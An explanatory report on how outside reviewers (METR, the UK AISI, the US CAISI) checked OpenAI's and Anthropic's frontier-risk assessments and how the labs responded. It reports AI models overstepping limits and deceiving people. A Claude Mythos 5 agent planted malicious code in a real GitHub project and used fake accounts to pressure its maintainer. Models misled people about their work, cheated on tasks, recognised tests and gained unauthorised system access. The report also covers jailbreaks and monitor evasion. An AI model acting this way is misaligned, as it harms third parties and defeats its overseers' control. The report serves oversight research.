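OpenAI therefore trained private versions of the larger model as an attacker would, to stop refusing requests and to be as capable as possible in biology or hacking (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). It assumed an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

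They wanted to know whether a retrained model could reach "High", the capability level in OpenAI's safety framework at which a model significantly increases existing risks of severe harm. In biology, that means giving novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating known biological threats.

The retrained versions did worse overall than o3, an earlier OpenAI model that the company had placed below High. In biology they did slightly better than the best open-weight rivals, but Wallace and colleagues had not retrained those rivals in the same way, so the true gap was probably smaller. SecureBio ran its own tests and placed the retrained model above DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model, and below o3. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High, and the results contributed to the decision to release it.

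### What the reviewers could recommend

OpenAI invited three reviewers: METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang. OpenAI later explained that it asked for a methodology review because few organisations outside the major AI companies have the infrastructure to repeat such experiments. The reviewers received a draft of the paper, private details of the training data and results from a trial run on another OpenAI model, o4-mini. They then had a one-hour question session with the authors. OpenAI received their recommendations while it could still change the tests, and took them into account when it ran the experiments on gpt-oss.

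According to METR's account of the review, each recommendation had to be relevant to catastrophic risk and had to either improve how OpenAI drew out dangerous capabilities or add an evaluation. OpenAI also had to be able to carry it out within 14 business days, using data it could obtain. An earlier version of the guidelines also covered mitigations, which is why METR's list includes a mitigation.

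The review's terms excluded the hardest questions. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights. OpenAI also did not ask it to consider attackers or companies with more resources than the paper assumed, such as a biology start-up that retrained the model extensively and then published its own version. A study that needed months of laboratory work would not have qualified either. OpenAI reasonably asked for advice it could use before the launch, but the limits also meant that no recommendation could delay the launch by much.

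METR also worked under a nondisclosure agreement and, as with its earlier report on GPT-5, needed OpenAI's approval to publish.

### The tally

METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent. Several concerned ProtocolQA, a test of finding and fixing errors in laboratory procedures. OpenAI's o3 had beaten the human experts on all of the four biology tests except ProtocolQA, so a model's score on that test seemed likely to determine whether OpenAI would class the model as High.

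The six urgent requests, and what METR found when it read the published paper, were:

- Check that ProtocolQA gives reliable results. An earlier version had overestimated performance, and OpenAI corrected it and retested all the models.
- Train the model on material closer to ProtocolQA. OpenAI added a new set of practice problems.
- Show how results change when the model gets more computing power during a test. OpenAI published this for one evaluation.
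- State what money, skill and data the imagined attacker has. OpenAI added a definition.
- Separate the questions a model refused from those it could not answer. OpenAI published results for a version trained not to refuse.
- Publish clear criteria for calling a model High, and justify the use of ProtocolQA. OpenAI explained why it used the test but did not publish the criteria.

METR counts the first five as implemented and the last as partially addressed. The table sets them beside the 11 less urgent recommendations.

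| Kind of recommendation | Urgent, implemented | Less urgent, implemented | All, implemented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing out capabilities | 4 of 4 | 1 of 3 | 5 of 7 |
| Additional evaluations | 1 of 1 | 1 of 5 | 2 of 6 |
| Mitigations | None made | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| Other information | 0 of 1 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 3 |
| Total | 5 of 6 | 3 of 11 | 8 of 17 |

METR also writes that OpenAI reported adopting nine of the 17 recommendations, one more than METR counted. The difference is probably the recommendation about the criteria for High. OpenAI lists it as implemented in the model card, saying that it "clarified the preparedness criteria".

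OpenAI corrected documents and changed tests, which are second- and third-level responses. Neither METR nor OpenAI describes any change to gpt-oss itself. Better tests could have led OpenAI to change the model or the release plan if they had shown the model to be more dangerous than OpenAI thought, but they did not show this. Even after the extra training, the model fell short of human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. Most or all of this work would not count as a documented response in the Belfer Center study.

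METR checked the responses by reading the paper, without rerunning the tests. Reading is enough to confirm that OpenAI added a definition or a graph, but it gives weaker assurance that the new training was done well.

It is also unclear how much OpenAI would have done without the review. OpenAI's model card lists the extra training material among the changes that followed the reviewers' advice. But Wallace and colleagues say it was added because their first experiments had shown that the model trailed the experts most at troubleshooting procedures. Both accounts can be true, but OpenAI might well have added the material anyway.

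### Why the urgent requests did better

OpenAI implemented five of the six urgent recommendations but only three of the other 11. A random pick of eight from the 17 would include at least five urgent ones only about 4% of the time. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI had little time and started with the recommendations METR called important, which is how a company should use such labels.

The amount of work involved may also have mattered. Several of the urgent requests were for a definition, a graph or a clearer breakdown of results. Five of the less urgent ones were for additional evaluations, and OpenAI implemented only one of those. Each recommendation was supposed to fit into 14 business days, but all 17 together may not have. The amount of work is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because the same gap appears among the seven requests about drawing out capabilities, although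 seven are too few to prove much.

Publicity may also have influenced OpenAI. METR describes each urgent request but gives only totals for most of the others. If OpenAI had refused an urgent request, readers would have known exactly what it refused, but they cannot identify most of the eight less urgent requests it left undone or judge whether they mattered. If publicity did influence OpenAI, reviewers could get more done by publishing every recommendation, even without a regulator or insurer behind them. The review cannot show whether it did, because the urgent requests were also more important and possibly easier to carry out.

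METR may also have been generous in counting recommendations as implemented. It had asked for results at different levels of computing power in both biology and hacking, but it counted this request as implemented after noting a graph for one evaluation.

### The criteria that OpenAI kept private

The criteria for High matter because the exercise was meant to show that gpt-oss fell short of them. Comparisons with human experts do not by themselves settle whether a model meets the criteria, because the result can depend on which expert score is used. On one biology test, every model that OpenAI compared scored above 63%, which four-fifths of the experts did not exceed, but below the experts' consensus score of 80%. METR wanted OpenAI to publish which expert scores a model would have to beat, and why.

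OpenAI first replied that it decides through "a holistic process" that considers test results, threat models, safeguards and other factors. METR notes that this is consistent with OpenAI's safety framework, which treats test results as indications and leaves room for judgement. When METR raised the matter again after the paper came out, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, meaning thresholds fixed in advance. OpenAI did not tell METR what the thresholds were, how it had chosen them or how the registration worked.

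The two replies are compatible if the thresholds inform a broader judgement. ProtocolQA is also a good argument against a purely mechanical rule, because a company that followed the scores automatically would have relied on a version of the test that overstated what models could do. But neither point explains why OpenAI could not show the thresholds to METR, which was already bound to secrecy. Fixing thresholds in advance stops a company from moving them after it sees the results, but outsiders can rely on that only if somebody else holds a copy. METR suggested that OpenAI could update its thresholds regularly, as long as it shared them with the public or outside reviewers before each evaluation that used them.

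METR's task was to check that OpenAI had stated and justified the thresholds clearly. METR had not asked to judge whether they were right. OpenAI declined to provide information that METR needed even for this narrow review.

METR's account of how OpenAI followed up on the request for criteria originally mentioned differences between the published paper and the earlier draft. OpenAI asked METR to remove this because the company considers unpublished drafts confidential. METR complied, disclosed the removal in a note and said its conclusions had not changed.

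A company has ordinary reasons to keep drafts private, since drafts are meant to be revised. But the passage concerned the one urgent recommendation that METR does not count as implemented. Readers cannot tell whether the draft was more or less specific about the criteria than the published paper, though they do know from METR's note that something is missing. The contract gave OpenAI the power to approve the text, and METR's openness about the edit was the main check on how OpenAI used that power.

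### What OpenAI refused, and why

According to OpenAI's model card, the three reviewers made 22 recommendations in total, and OpenAI acted on 11. It acted on nine of the 12 that the reviewers had marked urgent but only two of the other ten, much the same pattern as in METR's count.

The two sets of figures are inconsistent. Subtracting METR's 17 recommendations, six of them urgent, from the totals leaves five recommendations from the other reviewers but six urgent ones, which is impossible. OpenAI may have merged overlapping requests, or METR may have changed some of its labels.

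OpenAI lists ten changes without naming who asked for each. Six correspond to METR's urgent requests. The others include updating a virology test, describing more clearly which experts the models were compared with, and trying stronger software tools around the model in the hacking tests. SecureBio supplies the virology questions, so it may well have requested that update.

OpenAI also explains why it refused three urgent recommendations:

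- A reviewer wanted it to give the model many attempts at each task and keep the best one, in all the evaluations. OpenAI had partly done this elsewhere and expected little further gain.
- A reviewer wanted it to drop ProtocolQA from the thresholds because the test covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI replied that the test measures something its other tests miss, and that broader changes to its criteria were out of scope for this release.
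- A reviewer wanted it to measure how far an open model could help with requests that closed models refuse. OpenAI replied that closed models hardly ever refused the harmless stand-in tasks it used, so the comparison would reveal little.

All three reasons are specific enough for another expert to dispute, so they are more useful than a general statement that OpenAI considered the advice. The second deserves the most scrutiny, because keeping ProtocolQA also made it easier to argue that o3, and weaker models such as gpt-oss, were below High. It was the only one of the four tests on which o3 had not beaten the experts. Dropping it might not have changed the outcome, because o3 also fell short of the experts on a new troubleshooting test that OpenAI had added. Without the criteria, outsiders cannot tell how much keeping ProtocolQA mattered.

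OpenAI published no reasons for not adopting the other eight recommendations. The card's web version has the same two lists and adds nothing about these eight. METR confirms that OpenAI gave METR reasons for refusing recommendations, so the reviewers probably know more than the public.

### After gpt-oss

In November 2025 OpenAI said that it hoped to use methodology reviews in other cases where outsiders could not practically run the tests themselves. It is unclear whether it has published a second list of adopted and refused recommendations. Neither the introduction to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) nor the safety overview in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has one, although the GPT-5.6 introduction says that OpenAI reproduces the jailbreaks people report, blocks them and tests again. The Astra card opens with a dated log of corrections, such as revised health scores after OpenAI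 found that it had set up a test wrongly. The log would be a natural place to record changes requested by outsiders, but its entries do not show who prompted each correction.

OpenAI's guidance of May 2026 asks evaluators to state what a test is meant to establish and to choose the set-up accordingly. To find out what a model can do, they should give it the best tools and budget that a capable user would have. To compare models, they should keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same. To test a safeguard, they should use the strongest attack that a realistic opponent could mount with a stated budget. They should also check whether the score could be distorted because the model refused, exploited a flaw in the scoring, had seen the answers before or did badly on purpose, or because the task itself was broken.

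Some of this advice closely resembles METR's request a year earlier that OpenAI count refusals separately and specify the attacker's resources. Evaluators who follow the advice will also give a developer fewer grounds for dismissing an unwelcome result. In return, OpenAI offers them guidance on getting the best performance from its models and, where a test requires it, access to the models' reasoning. It does not commit to responding to their findings, replying by a certain date or publishing its reasons when it refuses a recommendation.

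## METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, includes outside review in its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI, by contrast, had not promised anyone an outside review of gpt-oss. METR published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. Two of the reviews have two versions, one on the report as METR received it and another that accounts for Anthropic's revisions, so readers can see which objections Anthropic addressed.

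### A policy that Anthropic can rewrite

Version 2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from October 2024, promised an outside check about once a year on whether the company was following its own procedures. Under version 3, from February 2026, Anthropic writes a risk report every three to six months and will "work towards a practice of" seeking comprehensive, public outside review of these reports. The blogger thezvi points out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic can change the policy at any time, and advises readers to treat it as a plan.

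Version 3 also dropped an earlier commitment to slow down or stop if Anthropic could not give enough assurance about risk. According to thezvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has defended the change as necessary for flexibility. The change weakened the reviewers' position, because under the old commitment a reviewer who found the assurance inadequate could at least have argued that Anthropic had to slow down.

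The Long-Term Benefit Trust has more power than any reviewer. Its members have no financial stake in Anthropic, and it can choose a majority of the company's board. thezvi lists it, with the board and senior executives, among those who can veto big advances in capability. In principle, the Trust could ask for an outside review and withhold its approval until it had read the result. METR doesn't mention the Trust in its accounts of its first three reviews. It describes Anthropic's staff sending drafts and answering questions, so the demand for these reviews appears to have come from Anthropic's management.

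### October 2025: a question about training

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote the first of these reports, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, as practice for obligations that the policy might later impose. They concluded that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not fully negligible risk of "sabotage", meaning a model acting on its own, against its developers' intentions, in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. They reasoned that the models were unreliable at long, complex tasks, could not reliably hide their reasoning on such tasks and were unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

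METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk was very low but raised three significant objections:

- A model could learn to pursue a bad goal without writing about it in its chain of thought, so people who monitor that text might see nothing wrong.
- It could also learn to recognise tests and behave well only in them. METR thought Anthropic was too confident that this had not distorted its alignment assessment, the set of tests for whether a model has harmful goals.
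- Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of sabotaging safety research or poisoning the training data of future models.

One of METR's questions led Anthropic to correct parts of its risk report. METR had asked it to confirm a list of assumptions, including that training had not rewarded or punished the model for what it wrote in its chain of thought. If a company penalises suspicious reasoning, the model may learn to hide the reasoning and keep the behaviour. Anthropic first answered that such pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic did new analysis and found that the pressure may not have been negligible. It also proposed steps to reduce the pressure on future models, which would be a fourth-level response if it carried them out.

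METR wanted to check the answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them, but it had completed only one interview by the time it published. That interview revealed no substantial inconsistencies, though a single interview is weak evidence for a long list of assumptions.

An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant and 17 minor issues, while the published version lists three significant and nine minor ones. The difference is only a rough measure of what Anthropic fixed, because METR also added new issues and dropped some after Anthropic explained them privately.

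METR recommended that Anthropic collect incidents more thoroughly and share them with reviewers, test its monitoring systems on models known to misbehave, and test whether models can tell an evaluation from real use. It also asked for ways to establish what models cannot do once they can handle tasks that take people tens or hundreds of hours.

### March 2026: Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic made much the same claim about a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, which it released in February 2026. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it raised two major objections.

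The first concerned evaluation awareness, a model's ability to detect that it is in a test. Anthropic relied heavily on artificial scenarios, including "honeypots" that tempt a model to misbehave. METR expected that models could recognise these as artificial, which would make good behaviour in them weak evidence of how the models behave elsewhere. METR also knew that Opus 4.6 had misbehaved outside such scenarios, cheating in more than 10% of runs on one set of long software tasks. That was probably over twice the rate of its predecessor, Opus 4.5, although METR calls the comparison "not rigorous".

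METR also found very little evidence about the limits of what the model could do by itself. Anthropic's main evidence was a survey of 16 employees, which METR did not trust to catch new dangerous abilities.

METR sent Anthropic a draft on 25 February, and Anthropic returned a revised report on 3 March. The table compares METR's assessments of the two versions of the report.

| | Report of 11 February | Report of 3 March |
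|---|---|---|
| Significant issues | 8 | 6 |
| Minor issues | 15 | 9 |
| Recommendations | 9 | 9 |
| Claim that Anthropic's training is unlikely to produce dangerous goals | Mostly agree | Agree |
| Claim that the model could not hide such goals from Anthropic's tests | Uncertain | Uncertain |

Two significant issues disappeared. The first was that Anthropic had attributed misalignment almost entirely to reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards, and had neglected earlier stages of training. The second was that the report did not state clearly enough which abilities a model would need for sabotage. Several of the minor issues that disappeared concerned reasoning that Anthropic had not explained. Anthropic also added information about a test of rare, hard-to-catch sabotage, after telling METR privately that the model had scored low.

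All of these are second-level responses, and they made the report better. None of the issues that METR withdrew required a new experiment or a stronger safeguard. In the second version, METR repeated all nine recommendations unchanged, including one direct request for a stronger safeguard, which was to extend the monitoring of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, from 10% of its activity to nearly all of it. Six days was too short for most of this work, so the two documents show only what Anthropic could fix quickly.

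To guard against misreading, the 2025 pilot report listed conditions that had to hold for its conclusion to apply to later models. One was that no other major AI developer used Claude on a large scale with possibly weaker safeguards. Anthropic left this condition out in February. METR asked Anthropic to restore it, but it was still missing on 3 March.

Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions during the review, and some of the answers changed METR's assessment without appearing in the report. For example, Anthropic had scanned its training environments for incentives to seek power. It told METR that the scan had failed on 4% of them and that staff had looked over those separately. METR then downgraded a significant issue to a minor one.

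In another private answer, Anthropic told METR about flaws in an experiment that tested whether the model could carry out suspicious side tasks unnoticed. Anthropic thought the true score was probably lower than the published one. This made METR slightly less worried about the model's ability and slightly more worried about errors elsewhere in the report. Anthropic deserves credit for volunteering the information, but readers of the public report would have seen only the original score.

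### May 2026: the survey of 16 employees

The same survey was even more important to Anthropic's general risk report of February 2026. The company argued that Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development (R&D) in any field. Opus 4.6 was too capable for most of Anthropic's autonomy tests to measure, so the company relied mainly on what its staff thought.

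Anthropic asked 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher at the company within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Three first said this was likely, and two said it was already possible. Anthropic then contacted those five and afterwards reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

In March METR wrote that all five had changed their answers. By the time of its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, it had learned that one of them never directly answered the question. Anthropic counted the missing answer as a no and told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". In fact, 15 employees thought the replacement unlikely and one had not said. METR found the error only when it looked at the survey a second time, after receiving the list of questions and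 details of the follow-up.

One missing answer hardly changes the result. The answer options are a bigger problem, because the most sceptical one was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 employees had privately put the chance at 40%, which is not very low, Anthropic could have reported the same result.

METR also thought the framing might have pushed people towards reassuring answers. Anthropic introduced the survey as a main input for ruling the threshold in or out, and in the table with the key question it asked about abilities "we don't expect to see". It followed up only with employees whose answers implied more risk, though METR saw no sign that Anthropic had pressed them hard. METR doubts such surveys in any case because of its own 2025 trial, in which experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster when they had taken 19% longer.

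METR had two further objections to the argument itself. Anthropic treated AI research as an early indicator for other fields, such as biology, without justifying that assumption. It also considered only full automation, but progress could still speed up enormously if AI systems did all the engineering and ran all the experiments while people chose the direction.

METR agreed with Anthropic's report that the risk was very low, but found the report's evidence inadequate to establish this. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed if that had been its only evidence. It also relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field.

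METR again prepared two versions of its review. In the second, it removed one significant issue, the miscounted answer, and one minor issue, that Anthropic had left the word "modest" out of its description of the survey question. This left four significant and three minor issues, down from five and four. Both corrections are second-level. METR removed the issues because it expected Anthropic to make the corrections, which Anthropic had promised but not yet made when METR finished the second version.

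Anthropic could fix the larger faults only by running a new survey, not by editing. METR recommended offering an answer such as "less than 1%", recruiting more participants and using neutral wording. It also suggested tracking other signs of acceleration, such as how efficiently new algorithms use computing power.

### METR's own report on four companies

While reviewing Anthropic's arguments, METR also tried writing a risk assessment of its own. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. It examines the risk of "rogue deployment", in which agents operate outside their developer's control. METR combined tests of ability with a collection of incidents. In its June progress report, METR (2026) charted each incident by how deceptive the agent was and how far it knowingly went beyond what the user wanted.

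The four companies accepted this arrangement as a pilot. METR stated that, apart from gaps marked in the text, none of them had removed anything important to its conclusions. A joint exercise makes it easier to take part, because no company has to expose its weaknesses while its rivals stay silent. But the companies' willingness to take part does not show that any of them changed a safeguard afterwards.

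### The August report and the reviews of autumn 2026

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic published a new risk report on Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2, an unreleased model that it used internally. Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". According to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*, the reasons included tests in which Mythos 5 misled people about the quality of its work and shut down a competing agent. METR's earlier criticism may have made Anthropic more cautious, but the new models' behaviour is enough to explain the change.

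In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in October, as their best guess, that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

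This was a fairly light review, based only on the internal version of the report. METR had started it before Anthropic announced deeper access for outside evaluators. Anthropic could veto publication, as it could in March and May, but it removed nothing. METR made small changes after Anthropic commented and kept its conclusions. Allowing a harsh assessment to be published counts in Anthropic's favour, but readers would have more reason to trust such reviews if the company had no veto.

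A fifth review followed on 5 November, this time with extensive access to private data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR, after reading her colleagues' research and Anthropic's policy, thought it looked as if the models had crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research.

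A disagreement about a threshold could matter more than one about a survey, because a company sets thresholds so that crossing them changes what it does. The threshold disagreement also bears on METR's complaint in May that Anthropic was looking only for full automation. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among its policy changes since February. METR's complaint may have contributed to that update, although Anthropic had plenty of its own reasons to revisit the threshold as its models improved.

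### What became of the recommendations

The reviews overlap enough that several requests can be followed over time. The last column gives the highest level of uptake that the public evidence supports, whether or not METR caused it.

| Request | When METR made it | What followed | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examine whether models recognise tests | October 2025, March 2026 | Anthropic listed the problem as a limitation in August 2026 | 1 |
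| Find better evidence of what models cannot do | October 2025, March and May 2026 | Anthropic relied on the staff survey in February 2026 | None by May 2026 |
| Test the monitoring systems | October 2025, March 2026 | Anthropic included evaluations of its automated monitoring in August 2026 | 3 |
| Collect incidents and share them | October 2025 | Anthropic searched its records more widely in August 2026 and found a missed incident | 3 |
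| Avoid training pressure on the chain of thought | Before October 2025 | Anthropic described countermeasures, but later disclosed further exposure | Possibly 4, but not lasting |

Evaluation awareness is the clearest case of slow progress. METR called it a significant issue in October 2025 and a major objection in March 2026. By August, Anthropic conceded that it "may be more prevalent than we believe", but still used its alignment assessment as one of the main grounds for thinking severe hidden misalignment very unlikely. The admission made the report more honest but did not supply the missing evidence. The problem is difficult, and METR had no ready solution for Anthropic to adopt.

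Anthropic responded well to the request about training pressure in 2025, when it corrected its report and described in a later system card how it had dealt with the pressure. The later record was disappointing. *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi's commentary on the August 2026 report, says the report disclosed that Anthropic had exposed chains of thought to grading pressure "quite a lot". It also lists a case in which agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring or restrictions. Even if both were mistakes, Anthropic had not turned its good intentions into reliable controls.

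The incident search is the best evidence that outside review made a difference. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found the cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the internet.

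According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), that scan missed a set of transcripts. Staff noticed them in August while assembling material for METR, and found a fourth incident. They then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to examine the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing else as serious. Anthropic itself links the discovery to its preparation for the outside review. It might have noticed the gap eventually without METR, but it had already published its results and believed the search was complete.

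### Reviews that came after release

The March review appeared weeks after Opus 4.6 was released to the public, and the May review appeared months after. The 2025 pilot also covered models that customers were already using. None of these reviews could have delayed the release of the models they examined.

Late reviews are still useful because Anthropic can apply the criticism to its next model, and METR can use evidence from real use that nobody has before a release. But METR would have had to be less reassuring if it had reviewed the same reports before release. In March it wrote that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents, and in May the record of public use helped to decide its verdict.

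The fourth incident also shows that a clean record is fragile evidence, because it partly reflects how hard people have looked for incidents. This one took place in January 2026 and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. METR's statement in March was still correct, because the incident happened in a test and not in public use. But neither METR nor, it seems, Anthropic knew about it then.

Amodei has said that Anthropic had models of the stronger Mythos class in February, before METR started the review that it published in May. METR noted that this review did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview. The gap matters especially for a report on automated research, because a developer can use a model to speed up its own research long before it sells the model. A review of Opus 4.6 could not establish whether the most capable system inside Anthropic was safe to use.

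### Agreement without adequate evidence

In all five reviews, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low or very low, even where it thought Anthropic had failed to show this. METR had good reason to report what it actually believed, because if it had rejected the conclusion over a poor argument, readers might have thought Opus 4.6 was dangerous when METR's own tests suggested otherwise.

But this approach reduces what the developer has to prove. METR calls a fault a "critical issue" only if it makes METR significantly disagree with the report's main conclusion. A report can therefore rest on very weak evidence and still have no critical issues, as long as METR has its own reasons to think the conclusion is true. METR acknowledged in May that without outside evidence, including its own research, it would probably have asked Anthropic for much more information and might have called some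 of the issues critical.

The company then has little reason to do the expensive work. It can correct the text and truthfully tell its board and customers that an independent reviewer agrees with it. Anthropic's behaviour in the spring fits this pattern. It corrected wording quickly but made little visible progress on better tests, although the short time between versions explains much of the lack of progress. Concern for its reputation, or for safety, still led it to make corrections that nobody could force it to make.

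METR could reduce the problem by giving equally prominent verdicts on whether the risk is low and whether the company has shown that it is. It came close to doing so in May. The second verdict would matter only if someone attached a consequence to it. Anthropic already reviews new models before using them internally, and it could require at that stage that its own evidence be sufficient to show the risk is low. The Trust could ask for the same before it approves a major advance.

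METR will find it harder to fill the gaps for future models. Anthropic had not released Model 2, so METR had no record of public use to draw on. The limited abilities that reassured METR in October may not last either. According to thezvi's summary, METR's November research found that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Once a model is capable enough to cause a catastrophe, the case for its safety will have to rest on the evidence about its goals and on the monitoring, the parts of Anthropic's argument that METR trusts least.

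## Government testers in Britain and the United States

METR could only publish its disagreements with Anthropic. Two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also test frontier models before and after release. A developer has more reason to please a government than to please a nonprofit such as METR, but neither body can order a developer to fix anything.

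### What the two institutes can and cannot do

AISI, which the British government set up in November 2023, is a research organisation within the science ministry. Its founding paper stated that it was not a regulator, and AISI has described its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as "ongoing voluntary collaborations". It does not certify models. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published in October 2024, explains that the science was too young for an outside test to show with confidence that a system is safe.

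CAISI was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce Department agency that does not regulate companies. Under agreements from August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic give it access to major new models before and after release, and it gives them feedback on possible safety improvements. In a 2025 statement on the renamed body, the Commerce Department told it to make voluntary agreements with developers and to lead unclassified evaluations of national-security risks. None of these arrangements lets CAISI delay a launch. The pledge that developers made at the White House in September 2026 is also voluntary, though there are proposals to make government review mandatory.

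The institutes can offer companies skilled attackers to test their models at the taxpayer's expense. AISI also argues that state-backed testers are uniquely able to build national-security information into their evaluations. Besides measuring how accurately a model answers questions about a pathogen, as a private tester can, a government tester may know at which step real attackers have failed. But the government tester may be unable to tell the company why a result matters.

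If a company responds badly, an institute can stop testing its models and deny the company the credibility that a government test brings. But the government would then lose early access to new models. AISI depends on developers for that access, which it needs because it estimated in 2024 that its most thorough tests could take several weeks.

Other parts of government hold the power to stop a model. In June 2026 the United States imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 over national-security concerns, forcing the company to suspend access, according to Kumari in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. The government had lifted the controls by 30 June. The account does not connect them to a CAISI finding. Still, developers that deal with CAISI know it belongs to the Commerce Department, which normally administers export controls.

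### The repairs of 2025

OpenAI described its work with both institutes in September 2025. CAISI had tested ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer and uses websites on a person's behalf, and found two security flaws. A skilled attacker could have used them to control the computer the agent was working on and impersonate the user on other sites. OpenAI's engineers first thought other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. CAISI then combined the flaws with a way of hijacking the agent, and the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed both flaws within one business day of CAISI's report. This changed a safeguard, which is a fourth-level response. The company did not describe a retest by CAISI.

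AISI had been attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse since May 2025 and sent more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. OpenAI responded by making engineering fixes, changing how it enforced its policies, and retraining its classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests and answers. AISI worked in rounds, so it could attack the safeguards again after OpenAI changed them. This comes closer to the fifth level, but OpenAI gave no repair times for these weaknesses.

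Anthropic published a similar account the same month. It had given the institutes early versions of the classifiers that guard its models, and the testers got past the classifiers in several ways, including by disguising harmful requests. One universal jailbreak led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards because a patch would have left the underlying weakness in place. The testers saw successive versions of the classifiers. Anthropic did not say how many weaknesses there were in total or how long it took to repair them.

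The companies wrote these accounts and chose what to include, so one business day is probably a best case. A quick repair also may not protect a system for long. In February 2026 AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, and later that year its experts got past GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards. By July AISI was also attacking the internal monitors that frontier companies use.

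### The test that reached real people

In July 2026 AISI found a serious problem with its own testing and another with a model. It was running a "capture the flag" exercise, in which an AI agent has to break into a simulated network and retrieve a protected piece of data. AISI ran the exercise 122 times with several models. The agents had open internet access, and AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to see the models' full abilities.

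On 28 July, its security staff noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. An agent running Claude Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real project on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. It was attempting a supply-chain attack, which means planting harmful code in software that other people will install. The agent had also created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused.

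AISI stopped the runs within an hour of the alert, but the behaviour had started three days earlier. AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, lists 19 unsanctioned actions in ten runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two in a single run. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. AISI found no resulting harm but thought several attempts had come close to succeeding.

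AISI accepted part of the blame. It had misconfigured some prompts, so the agent wrongly concluded that no permitted solution existed. It had not told the agents to leave real people alone, and it had no system for watching the runs live. However, Mythos 5 also acted outside its permitted limits in some runs where it had everything it needed to solve the task properly.

AISI dealt with its own faults fairly quickly. In August it promised to introduce live monitoring, check that tasks can be solved as intended, and require staff to justify internet access. By 23 October, open internet access was no longer standard in its cyber tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI also agreed to give METR the transcripts for an independent review.

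### What AISI found out about Mythos 5

A charitable explanation was that Mythos 5 had reasonably taken the maintainer for part of the simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. When a task gets too long for a model to process all at once, the model writes a summary of its work and continues from that. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They then either let the model continue, simulating the responses to its actions, or asked it directly about the maintainer.

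With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But it still attacked when it continued the task, and did so in all 25 runs with all 16 additions. Even after the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 runs.

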